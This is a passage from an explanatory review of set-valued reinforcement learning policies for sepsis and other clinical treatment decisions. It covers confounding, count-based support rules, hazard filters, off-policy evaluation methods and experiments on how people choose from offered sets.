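Some lists skipped a dose. For example, a list might include under 500 mL and 1 to 2 L but not the volume in between. This happened partly because the algorithm considered only actions that doctors had taken at least five times in that state. If no action reached five, it kept only the most frequent one. A doctor reading such a list cannot tell whether the middle dose did badly or was rarely given.

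### When everything and nothing look alike

In some states, the policy treated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressor as almost the same as giving neither. Tang and colleagues note that doctors usually reserve the highest doses for the sickest patients. They suggest that these patients may be so ill that doing "everything" or "nothing" leads to similar outcomes.

The way the algorithm builds its sets makes this explanation harder to accept. With negative rewards, which fall outside the algorithm's theorems, even the best treatment fails the 5 per cent test if a patient is more likely to die than survive. Barring estimation errors, the pairing of maximum treatment with no treatment must therefore come from states in which patients' estimated chance of survival was at least even. At 60 per cent survival, two treatments can appear in the same set only if their estimates differ by no more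 than half a percentage point. It is plausible that no dose helps a patient close to death, but much less plausible that maximum treatment and no treatment are interchangeable for patients with a better than even chance of survival.

The rival explanation is confounding by severity. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, for reasons they only partly record, so the survival rate after a treatment partly reflects how ill the patients who received it were.

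The count rule gives a reason to suspect this. Two such different actions can share a list only if, in that state, doctors gave very high doses of both drugs at least five times and withheld both at least five times. Doctors are unlikely to treat similar patients so differently, so the state probably contains two kinds of patients whom the clustering failed to separate. Researchers could check by comparing the untreated and heavily treated patients within each state on measurements such as lactate, or on whether their blood pressure was rising or falling.

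An invented example shows how the two treatments could have equal estimates. Suppose that, among patients in the same state, the severely ill survive 65 per cent of the time with the highest doses and 50 per cent of the time without treatment, while milder cases survive 70 per cent of the time without treatment. Only severely ill patients received the highest doses. Of the 100 patients who received nothing, 75 were mild cases and 25 were severe, and 65 survived. Recorded survival is 65 per cent for both treatments, so the policy lists both. If doctors relied on that list and withheld treatment from severely ill patients, 15 more in every 100 of them would die.

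Confounding can also keep a good treatment off the list. If 95 of the 100 untreated patients had been mild cases, 69 would have survived. The cut-off would then correspond to about 68 per cent survival, and the highest doses, at 65 per cent, would fall below it. For a severely ill patient, the list would include leaving the patient untreated but omit the highest doses, which work better. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct either list, because the estimates would converge on the same wrong values.

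### Why sicker patients had fewer options

Tang and colleagues compared four groups of states ranked by V\* and suggested that the healthier groups had more options because their patients were stable. But the relative margin would produce this pattern even if treatment mattered equally in every state. Suppose each state has five treatments whose survival rates are half a percentage point apart. On the ±100 scale, the margin allows a loss of 2.25 percentage points when the best treatment gives 95 per cent survival, so the policy offers all five. At 65 per cent survival, it allows a loss of 0.75 points, so the policy offers two. At 55 per cent, the policy offers only one.

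The count rule may add to the effect. Fewer actions reach the minimum of five in states with few patients, and states of extreme illness may well be among the smaller ones. But doctors use more combinations of drugs in very sick patients, which would have the opposite effect.

Applying an absolute margin to the same sepsis estimates would help separate these causes. If the sickest patients still had fewer options, the explanation based on stability would be more convincing. Tang and colleagues compare absolute and relative margins on FrozenLake, a simulated task, rather than on the sepsis data. The sepsis result therefore gives little evidence about how much treatment matters at different levels of illness.

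### What the records leave out

Critics of the AI Clinician raise the same problem of missing information. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of insensible fluid loss, the water a patient loses through the skin and breath. Hospitals do not record this loss electronically, so a system may advise more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A set-valued policy trained on the same data could offer several volumes of fluid that are all wrong for that patient.

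The records are also old. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the admissions date from 2001 to 2012. A policy learned from them can rank only the treatments that doctors used in those years, and its estimates reflect how well the rest of hospital care worked at the time.

The action records the total fluid given during a four-hour step, so a litre given in the first 20 minutes counts the same as a litre given evenly over the whole step. Wang and colleagues add that models with fixed steps make it hard to assess what happens to a patient between measurements. Two treatments may lead to the same reading at the end of a step even if one caused a dangerous fall in blood pressure during it.

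Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement, mentioned earlier, that every treatment has some chance of being used. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, write it for two treatments as

c₁ ≤ p(A = 1 | H) ≤ c₂, with 0 < c₁ ≤ c₂ < 1.

Here H is the patient's history and p(A = 1 | H) is the probability of receiving one of the treatments. A randomised trial meets the condition by design. In a hospital, doctors may never give some treatments to some kinds of patients, and then the records contain no data for estimating how those treatments would affect those patients.

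Even when doctors use a treatment, the records may contain few examples of it. The sepsis training set contained about 14,700 patients with roughly 14 four-hour steps each, or a little over 200,000 steps. If these steps were spread evenly over the 750 states and 25 actions, there would be about 11 examples of each action in each state. In practice doctors favour a few actions, so many others have fewer.

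Suppose an action has five examples, and the patients' chances of survival in the states they reach next have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over the five then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is twice the loss that a 5 per cent margin permits for a patient with a 95 per cent chance of survival. A poor treatment can therefore easily get onto the list if its five patients happened to do well.

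Errors of this size can also exclude good treatments. Suppose ten treatments all truly give 80 per cent survival, and each estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 87 per cent on average. The cut-off is then about 85 per cent, so the list will contain only about two of the ten, and doctors would see a firm recommendation even though all ten treatments are equally good.

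### Requiring enough similar cases

The minimum of five removes treatments that doctors almost never gave. Some newer methods also use counts during learning, so the algorithm cannot base a treatment's value on rare treatments that might follow it.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on children receiving extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). An ECMO machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the heart or lungs fail. The data covered 78 children and more than 6,000 hours. Each hour, the policy chose whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four settings, including the blood flow through the machine and the oxygen level in the ventilator. The reward combined hourly changes in measurements such as blood pressure and lactate with a score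 for brain injury.

The researchers sorted the patients' states into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each cluster. An action had support if its count reached a minimum of 5, 10 or 15, depending on the version. Suppose that in one cluster clinicians maintained the blood flow 80 times, raised it 16 times and lowered it 4 times. With a minimum of 5, lowering it has no support, so the policy lowers it 4 per cent of the time, as the clinicians did. The remaining 96 per cent goes to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated value. The learning step uses these same probabilities to estimate the value of future states.

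| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no support rule | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum count of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum count of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum count of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

A higher value is better. The unrestricted policy appears to be the best by far, but its recommendations differ from clinicians' choices in two-thirds of cases, and its estimates have the least evidence behind them in those cases. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues combined value and agreement into a single score, and the version with a minimum of 5 scored best. The score counts agreement with clinicians as a form of safety, although usual practice is not always safe. Clinicians also leave the settings unchanged most of the time, so a policy can match their choices simply by recommending no change. The researchers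 say that neither measure establishes that the treatment helps or is safe.

The counts are also weaker evidence than they seem because they count hours instead of children. Two-thirds of the data, split into 100 clusters, averages about 42 hours per cluster, and five examples of an action could all come from one child on one night. The sepsis rule has the same weakness, since one patient can supply five four-hour steps in less than a day. Counting distinct patients would be stricter. The ECMO method also checks each setting separately, so it may recommend four changes that clinicians often made one at a time but never together.

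This policy does not offer a list, but its support rule would work for one. Designers could remove actions without support and then apply a margin to the rest. They would have to decide what to show when only one action remains, because a doctor should respond differently depending on whether no alternative is nearly as good or too few patients received the alternatives.

### Offering what doctors already do

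Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, used a decision tree to sort patients into groups in which doctors behaved similarly. For each group, their policy offers the one, two or three treatments that doctors chose most often, and the clinician picks one. The tree can also show how often doctors chose each treatment.

The sepsis test used 11,482 patients from the same Boston database, with up to 24 hours of data per patient, 25 actions and rewards of ±100. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random splits of the data. The effective sample size in the table is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

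| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common treatments | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Standard Q-learning | 86.0 | 14 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The estimate that ranks choosing treatments at random as the best policy, with almost no deaths, is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. The Q-learning result is more believable only because it is less extreme. The estimate for offering the three most common treatments is much better supported. It is 3.5 points above current practice, which corresponds to a survival rate about 1.75 percentage points higher.

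Matsson and colleagues also studied 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and eight treatment options. The estimated value fell from 0.7 when the policy offered one treatment to 0.0 with two and −0.5 with three, compared with −1.1 for current practice. Adding options brought both the policy and its estimated value closer to those of current practice.

A common treatment is not necessarily a good one. If doctors in the records gave too much fluid, the list would include large volumes and leave out restrictive ones. The rule also offers three treatments to every patient, even when the third is far worse than the first. A margin could remove the third, but it would again require reliable estimates of value. These are difficult to get, as choosing by outcome among the three most common treatments reduced the effective sample size from 629 to 7.

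Unrecorded information may also make the common treatments look better than they are. Doctors who departed from the usual choice may have seen something that worried them, in which case their patients would have been sicker than the others in the same group. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding remains possible, and that it matters most when a policy uses recorded outcomes to choose treatments.

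### Letting a language model propose the candidates

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, propose treatments based on doctors' habits and use estimated outcomes to choose among them. They criticise policies such as the AI Clinician for searching all possible actions for the one with the highest value, which leads to treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

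Their system makes a recommendation every four hours:

1. A language model, trained to predict what clinicians did, reads the patient's measurements as labelled text and gives a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations.
2. The system draws eight candidates from these probabilities. Some are repeats, so there are 4.6 different treatments on average.
3. A separate numerical model, called a critic, gives each candidate two estimates of its long-term value. The system sets aside candidates whose two estimates differ too much, unless that would remove all of them.
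4. It recommends the remaining candidate with the highest value.

Drawing eight candidates limits how far the system can depart from clinicians' habits. If the language model gives a treatment a probability of 0.1 per cent, the treatment has at most a 0.8 per cent chance of being a candidate, and so of being recommended. But this limit depends on the language model's probabilities rather than on the number of similar patients in the records. Pei and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee enough data for every treatment it selects.

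The researchers trained and tuned the system on 4,493 patients and tested it on another 500. With survival scored +1 and death −1, one estimate gave the policy a value of 0.881 and clinicians 0.667, a difference of 0.214 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Ignoring discounting, that would reduce deaths from about 17 to 6 in every hundred patients. A benefit that large from adjusting two treatments should arouse suspicion. The estimate also had an effective sample size of only 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight.

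A second estimation method, which does not reweight patients, also favoured the policy, by 0.685 to 0.567. The two methods share the same fitted value model, so they are only partly independent. In 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where the system chose only the vasopressor dose, the difference was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which is compatible with no benefit.

Pei and colleagues also trained a policy in the style of the AI Clinician. Its estimated value was −0.517 under one evaluation method, far below the clinicians' value, and +0.646 under the other, above the clinicians' value. These results show that 500 patients' records were not enough to determine whether a policy of this type was better or worse than ordinary care. They do not prove that the original AI Clinician was harmful, because the two systems learned differently.

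The control experiments support restricting the candidates to treatments that clinicians would plausibly choose. When the critic alone searched all 25 actions, its estimated value by the second method was 0.684, about the same as the full system's. But its choices differed so much from the clinicians' that the researchers had to cap 92 per cent of the weights in the evaluation, against 47 per cent for the full system. Replacing the language model with a small numerical network gave similar values, so the benefit, if real, did not come from using language.

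The system shows the doctor one recommendation, but it has already produced a list of four or five candidates. Designers could show them all, with their values and the number of similar patients who received each. Because the candidates are drawn at random, designers would have to make the draw repeatable, or the same patient could get a different list each time a doctor opened the screen. They would also need to consider how the doses are defined. Pei and colleagues set the levels by quartiles of the doses in the records, so their highest fluid level begins at about 626 mL (assuming the data are in millilitres). Tang and colleagues' highest level begins at 2 L. A doctor who sees "highest fluid level" on a list from Pei and colleagues' system could reasonably give 700 mL or 3 L.

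### Hazard rules as filters

Counts and candidate lists rely on what doctors did in the past, whereas hazard rules can use medical knowledge that the records do not contain. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied such rules to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. From these hazards they identified unsafe scenarios, which they used to limit the actions available to the system.

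Festor and colleagues then changed the reward to reflect the safety constraints and trained a new version, which they report was safer and performed no worse. A system trained to avoid certain hazards should do better when tested for those same hazards, so the result is evidence that the training worked, not that patients would benefit. The researchers also note that doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for decisions that look hazardous, although the researchers selected the data to limit this problem.

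For a set-valued policy, designers can apply such rules directly to the list. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach to sepsis, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, usually give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and start vasopressors if shock persists. A filter based on this approach could remove every option without a vasopressor once a patient has received that much fluid and still has a pressure below 65. From the invented list of three sepsis treatments at the beginning, it would remove only 1 to 2 L of fluid without a vasopressor. It would also rule out no treatment as an option for such a patient, however good the estimate from the records looked.

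But the same source reports that a single pressure target no longer seems appropriate for every patient, and that the balance between fluids and vasopressors is still under debate. A strict filter could therefore remove the right treatment for some patients. The filter also depends on recorded information, so a rule against giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much has no effect if the doctor knows about the swelling but the record doesn't include it.

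Filtering a finished list preserves its worst-case guarantee as long as every state keeps at least one option, because the filter only removes choices the doctor could have made. If it removes every option in a state, the policy has to offer a treatment from outside the margin or nothing at all. Designers can avoid this by removing hazardous actions before training. V\* is then the best result that the permitted treatments can achieve, and the algorithm can use the whole margin for safe alternatives.

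How strict a filter should be also depends on whether the doctor can overrule it. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project, which includes the hazard study, examines how the ethical questions change with a system's level of autonomy. If doctors cannot overrule the list, the hazard rules need exceptions for unusual patients.

Liu and colleagues control risk differently. At each stage of treatment, their method looks for the rule with the greatest total benefit whose average risk stays below a limit that the designers choose. They developed it for problems such as type 2 diabetes, where stronger treatment lowers blood sugar but can cause dangerously low levels. Because the limit applies to the average, some patients can face far more risk than others. With a limit of 5 per cent, a rule could expose nine-tenths of patients to a 2 per cent risk and the rest to a 30 per cent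 risk, for an average of 4.8 per cent. A hazard filter would protect each patient in the higher-risk group.

The method also assumes that the harm at each stage depends only on the most recent treatment. This may be reasonable for a sudden fall in blood sugar, but excess fluid builds up over days. In sepsis, a safe limit on the next dose must account for all the fluid the patient has already received.

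## Estimating how patients would fare when a clinician makes the final choice

Count rules and hazard filters control which treatments reach the list, but the patient receives only the one the clinician picks. To estimate how patients would fare, researchers therefore have to make an assumption about how the clinician chooses as well as about the treatments.

### From a set to a value

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues represent the clinician by a choice function. For each offered set C and each patient's recorded characteristics x, it gives the probability δ(a | C, x) that the clinician picks treatment a. The set-policy value is the average outcome that results:

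V(C; δ) = E[ Σ δ(a | C, x) · μ(x, a) ].

Here μ(x, a) is the average outcome of treatment a in patients with characteristics x. The sum is over the offered treatments, and E is the average over patients.

Suppose a list contains three treatments with survival rates of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, and that doctors gave them to 30, 60 and 10 per cent of such patients, respectively, in the past.

| How the clinician picks | Calculation | Expected survival |
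|---|---|---|
| Always the best | 0.80 | 0.800 |
| In line with past practice (propensity) | 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.60 | 0.768 |
| At random (uniform) | (0.80 + 0.78 + 0.60) / 3 | 0.727 |
| Always the worst | 0.60 | 0.600 |

With the same list of treatments, 80 patients in a hundred could survive or 60 could, depending on what clinicians pick when they see it. Old records can't be used to predict those picks, because the clinicians who treated those patients hadn't seen a list. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore use the uniform and propensity choice functions in place of clinicians' real choices. If a hospital has a firm rule, such as always giving the lowest listed dose, researchers can use that instead.

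When lists are long, their value can depend heavily on how clinicians are assumed to choose from them. In the main simulation, the regression forest's lists had a value of 1.51 if clinicians picked at random and 1.96 if they followed past habits. Following past habits can do better than picking at random only if clinicians already tended to avoid the poor treatments.

### Reweighting past patients

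The table assumes that the survival rates are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from patients whom doctors treated in their own way, a task called off-policy evaluation. One method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would be likely to choose:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ, where wᵢ is the product of π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all decisions made for patient i.

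Rᵢ is the patient's total reward, π(a | s) is the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy, and b(a | s) is its probability under the behaviour policy. If the new policy always gives patients in state s a treatment that doctors gave to a quarter of them, each patient who received it has a weight of 4 and the rest have a weight of 0.

The formula needs a probability for every treatment. The language-model policy of Pei and colleagues outputs these, but if a policy only lists treatments, researchers have to add a choice function to assign the probabilities.

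Because the weights multiply, few long stays remain usable. If doctors agree with a single-action policy at half of all decisions, about one in 16,000 14-step stays will match the policy throughout. If a list of actions includes the doctor's choice 90 per cent of the time, 23 per cent of these stays will match the list throughout.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) found this problem in sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. These patients were also atypical, averaging 3.7 steps in intensive care compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay has fewer decisions on which the policy and the doctors can disagree. Even under a policy that always gave the doctors' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.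 Partly for this reason, Gottesman and colleagues favour policies that recommend several actions.

### Correcting a model's predictions

Researchers can also fit a model that predicts the outcome of each treatment, then average its predictions. This uses every patient's record, but any error in the model carries over into the result. Doubly robust estimation corrects the predictions with reweighted outcomes. For a single decision, the formula is

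V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ m̂(xᵢ) + wᵢ · (Yᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Yᵢ is the patient's actual outcome, and μ̂ is the model's prediction for the treatment the patient received. m̂ is the average prediction over the treatments the clinician might pick, and wᵢ is the probability that the clinician would pick the treatment the patient received, divided by that treatment's past frequency.

Suppose the three-treatment example has 1,000 patients and a clinician who picks at random. If the model predicts survival of 0.75 with the third treatment when the true figure is 0.60, averaging the predictions gives 0.777 instead of 0.727. The 100 patients who received the third treatment each have a weight of (1/3)/0.1, or 3.33, and their survival was 0.15 lower than predicted. The correction is −100 × 3.33 × 0.15 / 1,000, or −0.05, which brings the estimate back to 0.727.

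If the researchers also believed that doctors had given the third treatment to 20 per cent of patients, the weight would be 1.67 and the estimate 0.752. The method is called "doubly robust" because its estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the treatment frequencies are correct.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tested this in simulation by withholding one patient characteristic from the outcome model, the frequency model, or both. The estimates stayed close to the true value as long as at least one model included the characteristic. In a hospital, however, anything the staff did not record is missing from both models.

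For a course of treatment, researchers apply the correction at every step, starting with the last and working backward. A weighted version rescales the weights so that a few large ones don't make the estimate implausible, but this adds some bias. Gottesman and colleagues found that estimates for sepsis from the unweighted version spanned a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to +100.

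The weighted doubly robust estimates were steadier and favoured the learned policy, but the model they relied on biased them upward. Used alone, the model gave that policy a value of about 70. With the discounting used there, a value of about 50 would already mean that no patient died.

### The sepsis estimates

Tang and colleagues applied both doubly robust methods to the 4,189 patients in their test set. They evaluated softened policies, which spread 99 per cent of the probability over the offered actions and 1 per cent over the others.

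| Policy | Observed return | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 73.1 | | |
| Single best action | | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a 5% margin | | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| Drop from single action to sets | | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Tang and colleagues write that the value of the sets is within about 5–8 per cent of the optimum, which they consider a close match to the 5 per cent margin. The weighted estimate of 2.7 per cent is below that range.

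The margin limits the loss when the clinician always picks the worst option, but both figures estimate the loss from an average choice, because the probability is spread over the offered actions. In the three-treatment example, an average choice gives 0.727 and the worst gives 0.60. If a set's worst case is within 5 per cent of the optimum, its average is too, so if the 8.0 per cent drop is real, the sets have probably broken their margin. If the true drop is 2.7 per cent, the worst case could be within the margin or outside it.

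To estimate the worst case, researchers would have to evaluate a policy that always gives the lowest-valued treatment on the list. This policy again allows only one treatment at each decision, so few patients' records would match it.

The two estimates for the sets differ by 5.4 points, although neither standard error exceeds 0.63. Tang and colleagues calculated the standard errors by resampling the test patients, so they don't account for errors in the outcome model or the effect of sorting patients into different states. The effect of sorting can be large. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from new random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

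A percentage drop in return also differs from a percentage drop in survival. If we ignore discounting, the doubly robust estimates of 91.6 and 84.3 correspond to survival of 95.8 and 92.2 per cent. Deaths would nearly double, from 4.2 to 7.9 per hundred patients. They would rise from 3.9 to 5.2 under the weighted estimates.

Discounting makes the comparison with clinicians harder to interpret. About 13.8 per cent of the whole cohort died, which gives an undiscounted return of 72.5, so the observed 73.1 appears to be undiscounted. With γ at 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, even a policy that saved every patient would have a discounted return of only about 88. If the policy estimates are discounted, three of the four are impossibly high. If they are undiscounted, they imply that the single-action policy would cut deaths from more than 13 per cent to about 4 per cent by adjusting only fluids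 and vasopressors.

Softening also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Tang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 2,801, but this counts every usable patient equally, however small the weight. Suppose the single-action policy splits the remaining 1 per cent probability equally among the other 24 doses. Receiving one of those doses once then cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal. If 100 patients always received the recommended dose and 2,701 received a different dose once, the count would be 2,801, but the estimate would be about as precise as one from 100 patients. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of off-policy evaluation.

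### Apparent gains over clinicians

Researchers can check an evaluation method by applying it to policies that are obviously bad. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. A weighted importance estimate that used no outcome model ranked this policy above the clinicians' policy and the learned one. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards its score, and they were less ill than the rest. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) omits statistical off-policy evaluation of its sepsis policy because of this kind of error.

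*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a similar failure with laboratory tests. With weighted importance sampling, a policy that randomly ordered tests 1 per cent of the time appeared to gain more information than clinicians who ordered them more often.

Some researchers use a simpler check that also fails. They plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose a policy recommended, and treat lowest mortality where the two match as evidence that the policy works. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses. The same error could arise from comparing patients whose doctors happened to choose a treatment on a policy's list with patients whose doctors did not.

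Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent further clots in Korean stroke patients. The effective sample size was only 0.21 per cent of the actual sample, too small for importance weighting, so Rhee relied on a fitted value model. With disability after one year as the outcome, the learned policy appeared to beat physicians by 0.0133 in 35,744 patients (p = 0.001). When Rhee subtracted the disability that a separate model predicted using each patient's condition before treatment, the gain fell to −0.0004.

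In principle, this subtraction should not change the comparison between the policies, because the prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment and so lowers both scores by the same amount. The change suggests that the apparent treatment effect in the original estimate came from differences in severity. Rhee notes that the adjustment may also remove some real benefit, and that these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve.

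*DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, used doubly robust values to rank policies, then estimated each policy's mortality from that observed among clinicians' patients with similar returns. This avoids treating a return as a probability of survival, but an inflated return still leads to an inflated survival estimate. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, evaluation remains largely inconsistent across studies, so readers often can't compare their reported gains.

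### Estimating a value from past habits

The propensity choice function assumes that clinicians will choose among the listed treatments in the same proportions as before. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues give it its own doubly robust estimator:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [ m̂(xᵢ) + (1 if aᵢ is on the list, otherwise 0) / ĝ(xᵢ) · (Yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) ].

Here ĝ(x) is the estimated share of similar patients who received any listed treatment, and m̂(x) is their predicted average outcome. The only treatment information the estimator requires is whether the patient's treatment was on the list. If the list contains just the first two treatments from the example, ĝ is 0.9 and every patient who received either one has a weight of 1.11. With a random pick from all three, the weights would range from 0.56 to 3.33. For the worst case, patients who received the third treatment would have a weight of 10. The result depends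 on fewer patients when the assumed choices differ more from past practice.

If a list contains every treatment that clinicians used, ĝ is 1 and the estimate equals the average observed outcome. The value of 0.768 in the example is therefore the survival rate under current practice. Under this choice function, any gain over current practice comes from leaving treatments off the list. Dropping the third treatment, for example, raises the estimate to (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.78) / 0.9, or 0.787.

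In the trauma study, the policy offered both options to 15 per cent of test patients. Assuming that clinicians would choose between them as they did in the past gives these patients the same expected survival as present care, whatever the quality of the policy. The overall estimate can therefore differ from the clinicians' result only because of the patients for whom the policy recommended a single option.

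The method covers one decision per patient. For a course of treatment, researchers would have to multiply the weights over every step, and each choice would also affect which list the clinician saw next.

### When the assumed choices are wrong

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that the uniform value is a lower limit on the true value if clinicians do at least as well as random choice for every kind of patient and every list. Clinicians might not meet this condition. In the example, they might pick the third treatment half the time because it is easier to give. If they picked the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, survival would be 0.694, below the 0.727 expected from random choice.

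Clinicians can also fall below the random value for good reasons. A fertility doctor who always gave the lowest listed dose would accept slightly fewer follicles in exchange for a lower risk of ovarian hyperstimulation. Many patients would welcome that tradeoff, but it would break the assumption.

The choice functions also leave out what clinicians learn at the bedside, because they depend only on the list and the recorded characteristics. Records from before the list existed can't show how often that knowledge would improve or worsen clinicians' choices from the list.

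Clinicians may depart from their past habits once they see a list. Suppose the list contains only the first and third treatments, because the second is out of stock. The propensity rule splits choices in proportion to past use, with 75 per cent going to the first and 25 per cent to the third, which gives an estimated survival of 0.75. But if doctors who used to prefer the second treatment regard the third as its closest substitute, 70 per cent of choices might go to the third, and survival would be 0.66. The order of the list or a displayed survival rate could also shift choices.

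Every choice function in this framework also assumes that the clinician picks from the list, which suits an enforced set. With an advisory set, researchers need to add the probability that the clinician chooses something else. In Tang and colleagues' softened policies, this probability is 1 per cent at each step, which assumes almost complete compliance.

### Data from actual use

To replace these assumptions, a hospital would have to record each list as the clinician saw it, including the order and any figures beside the treatments. It would also have to record the patient's condition then, the treatment given (even if it was not on the list), the clinician's reason and the outcome. Four hundred choices for similar patients would give each choice frequency a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Researchers could then calculate the set-policy value with the observed frequencies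 instead of the uniform or propensity ones.

This would show what clinicians pick but not whether patients benefit, because the outcome predictions would still come from records in which sicker patients received different care. To test whether patients benefit, the hospital could randomly assign clinicians or wards to see a list, a single recommendation or no advice, and compare survival. Detecting a difference between 80 and 78 per cent survival would take about 6,500 patients per group by the usual formula, and more if the hospital assigned whole wards.

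The hospital would also have to keep collecting data, because clinicians may choose differently as they get used to the system. If the system prevents clinicians from giving treatments outside the set, the new records will contain no evidence about those treatments, so researchers can't use the records to find out whether excluding them was a mistake.

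## How people choose from a set, and what clinicians do with advice

Researchers have tested set-valued policies on people in two online games, where the players were not clinicians and no patients were at risk. Studies of clinicians are closer to hospital practice, but most tested a single recommendation rather than a set. Both kinds of study record what people pick when a system advises them or narrows their options, whereas a choice function is only an assumption about what they would pick.

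### Optional hints in a web game

Milani Fard and Pineau would have preferred to test their sets on physicians, but such studies are costly and hard to arrange, so they built a game that uses a version of Wikipedia made for schools. The player gets a target word, such as "marriage", and has ten moves to reach as many pages containing it as possible. To move, the player clicks any word on the current page. The game searches the site for that word together with a keyword from the page, and opens one of the top eight results at random.

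To learn a policy, they sorted the pages into 20 topics, which served as states. Each action was a group of 20 keywords typical of one topic. A computer made 200,000 random moves to supply the data, and each page with the target word earned a reward of 1.

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then played with or without hints. The hints were highlighted words from a set-valued policy with a margin of 10 per cent, and players could click any other word instead. The computer also played alone, clicking a random keyword from the best action. The table gives the average number of target pages reached, and the p-values compare people with and without hints.

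| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with hints | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

For the first three words, people with hints did 15 to 36 per cent better than people without them, and beat the computer. For "animal", the computer's policy did much worse than unaided people, and the hints made no clear difference. The benefit of hints was statistically significant for three words, but the result for "military" would not remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons, which weakens the evidence. Players with hints were 7 to 11 seconds faster on three of the four words and 4 seconds slower on "book". Milani Fard and Pineau also used three other words but could not collect enough data for them.

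The experiment shows that hints can help, but not that a set of actions helps more than a single one. No players saw hints from the best action alone. Each action was a group of keywords, so even a single action could have highlighted several words and left the player to pick the one closest to the target. The players may have beaten the computer only because it picked at random within the group.

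### Enforced sets in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested sets that players had to choose from. They recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees are dense. A burning tile that the player doesn't put out burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

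An AI agent, a neural network that learned from 150,000 simulated games, assigns a value to each burning tile. The system turns these values into an offered set as follows:

1. Rescale the values to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
2. Add a small random boost to every value except the highest.
3. Offer every tile whose value is now within ε of the highest.

The interface faded the other tiles and did not let players select them. Players could choose almost nothing but the agent's top-ranked tile at ε = 0, and any burning tile at ε = 1.

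Unlike an ordinary margin, this ε permits a loss that depends on the worst available action, because the values are rescaled. The invented table of sepsis treatments at the beginning had values of 62, 61, 59.5, 50 and 48. Ignoring the random boost, an ε of 0.1 would permit a loss of a tenth of the range, or 1.4 points, so the set would include the first two treatments. If the worst treatment had a value of 20 instead of 48, the permitted loss would be 4.2 points and the set would also include the third. A terrible treatment that nobody would use can therefore lengthen the list. The method also sets no limit on the total loss if the person picks the worst offered action every time.

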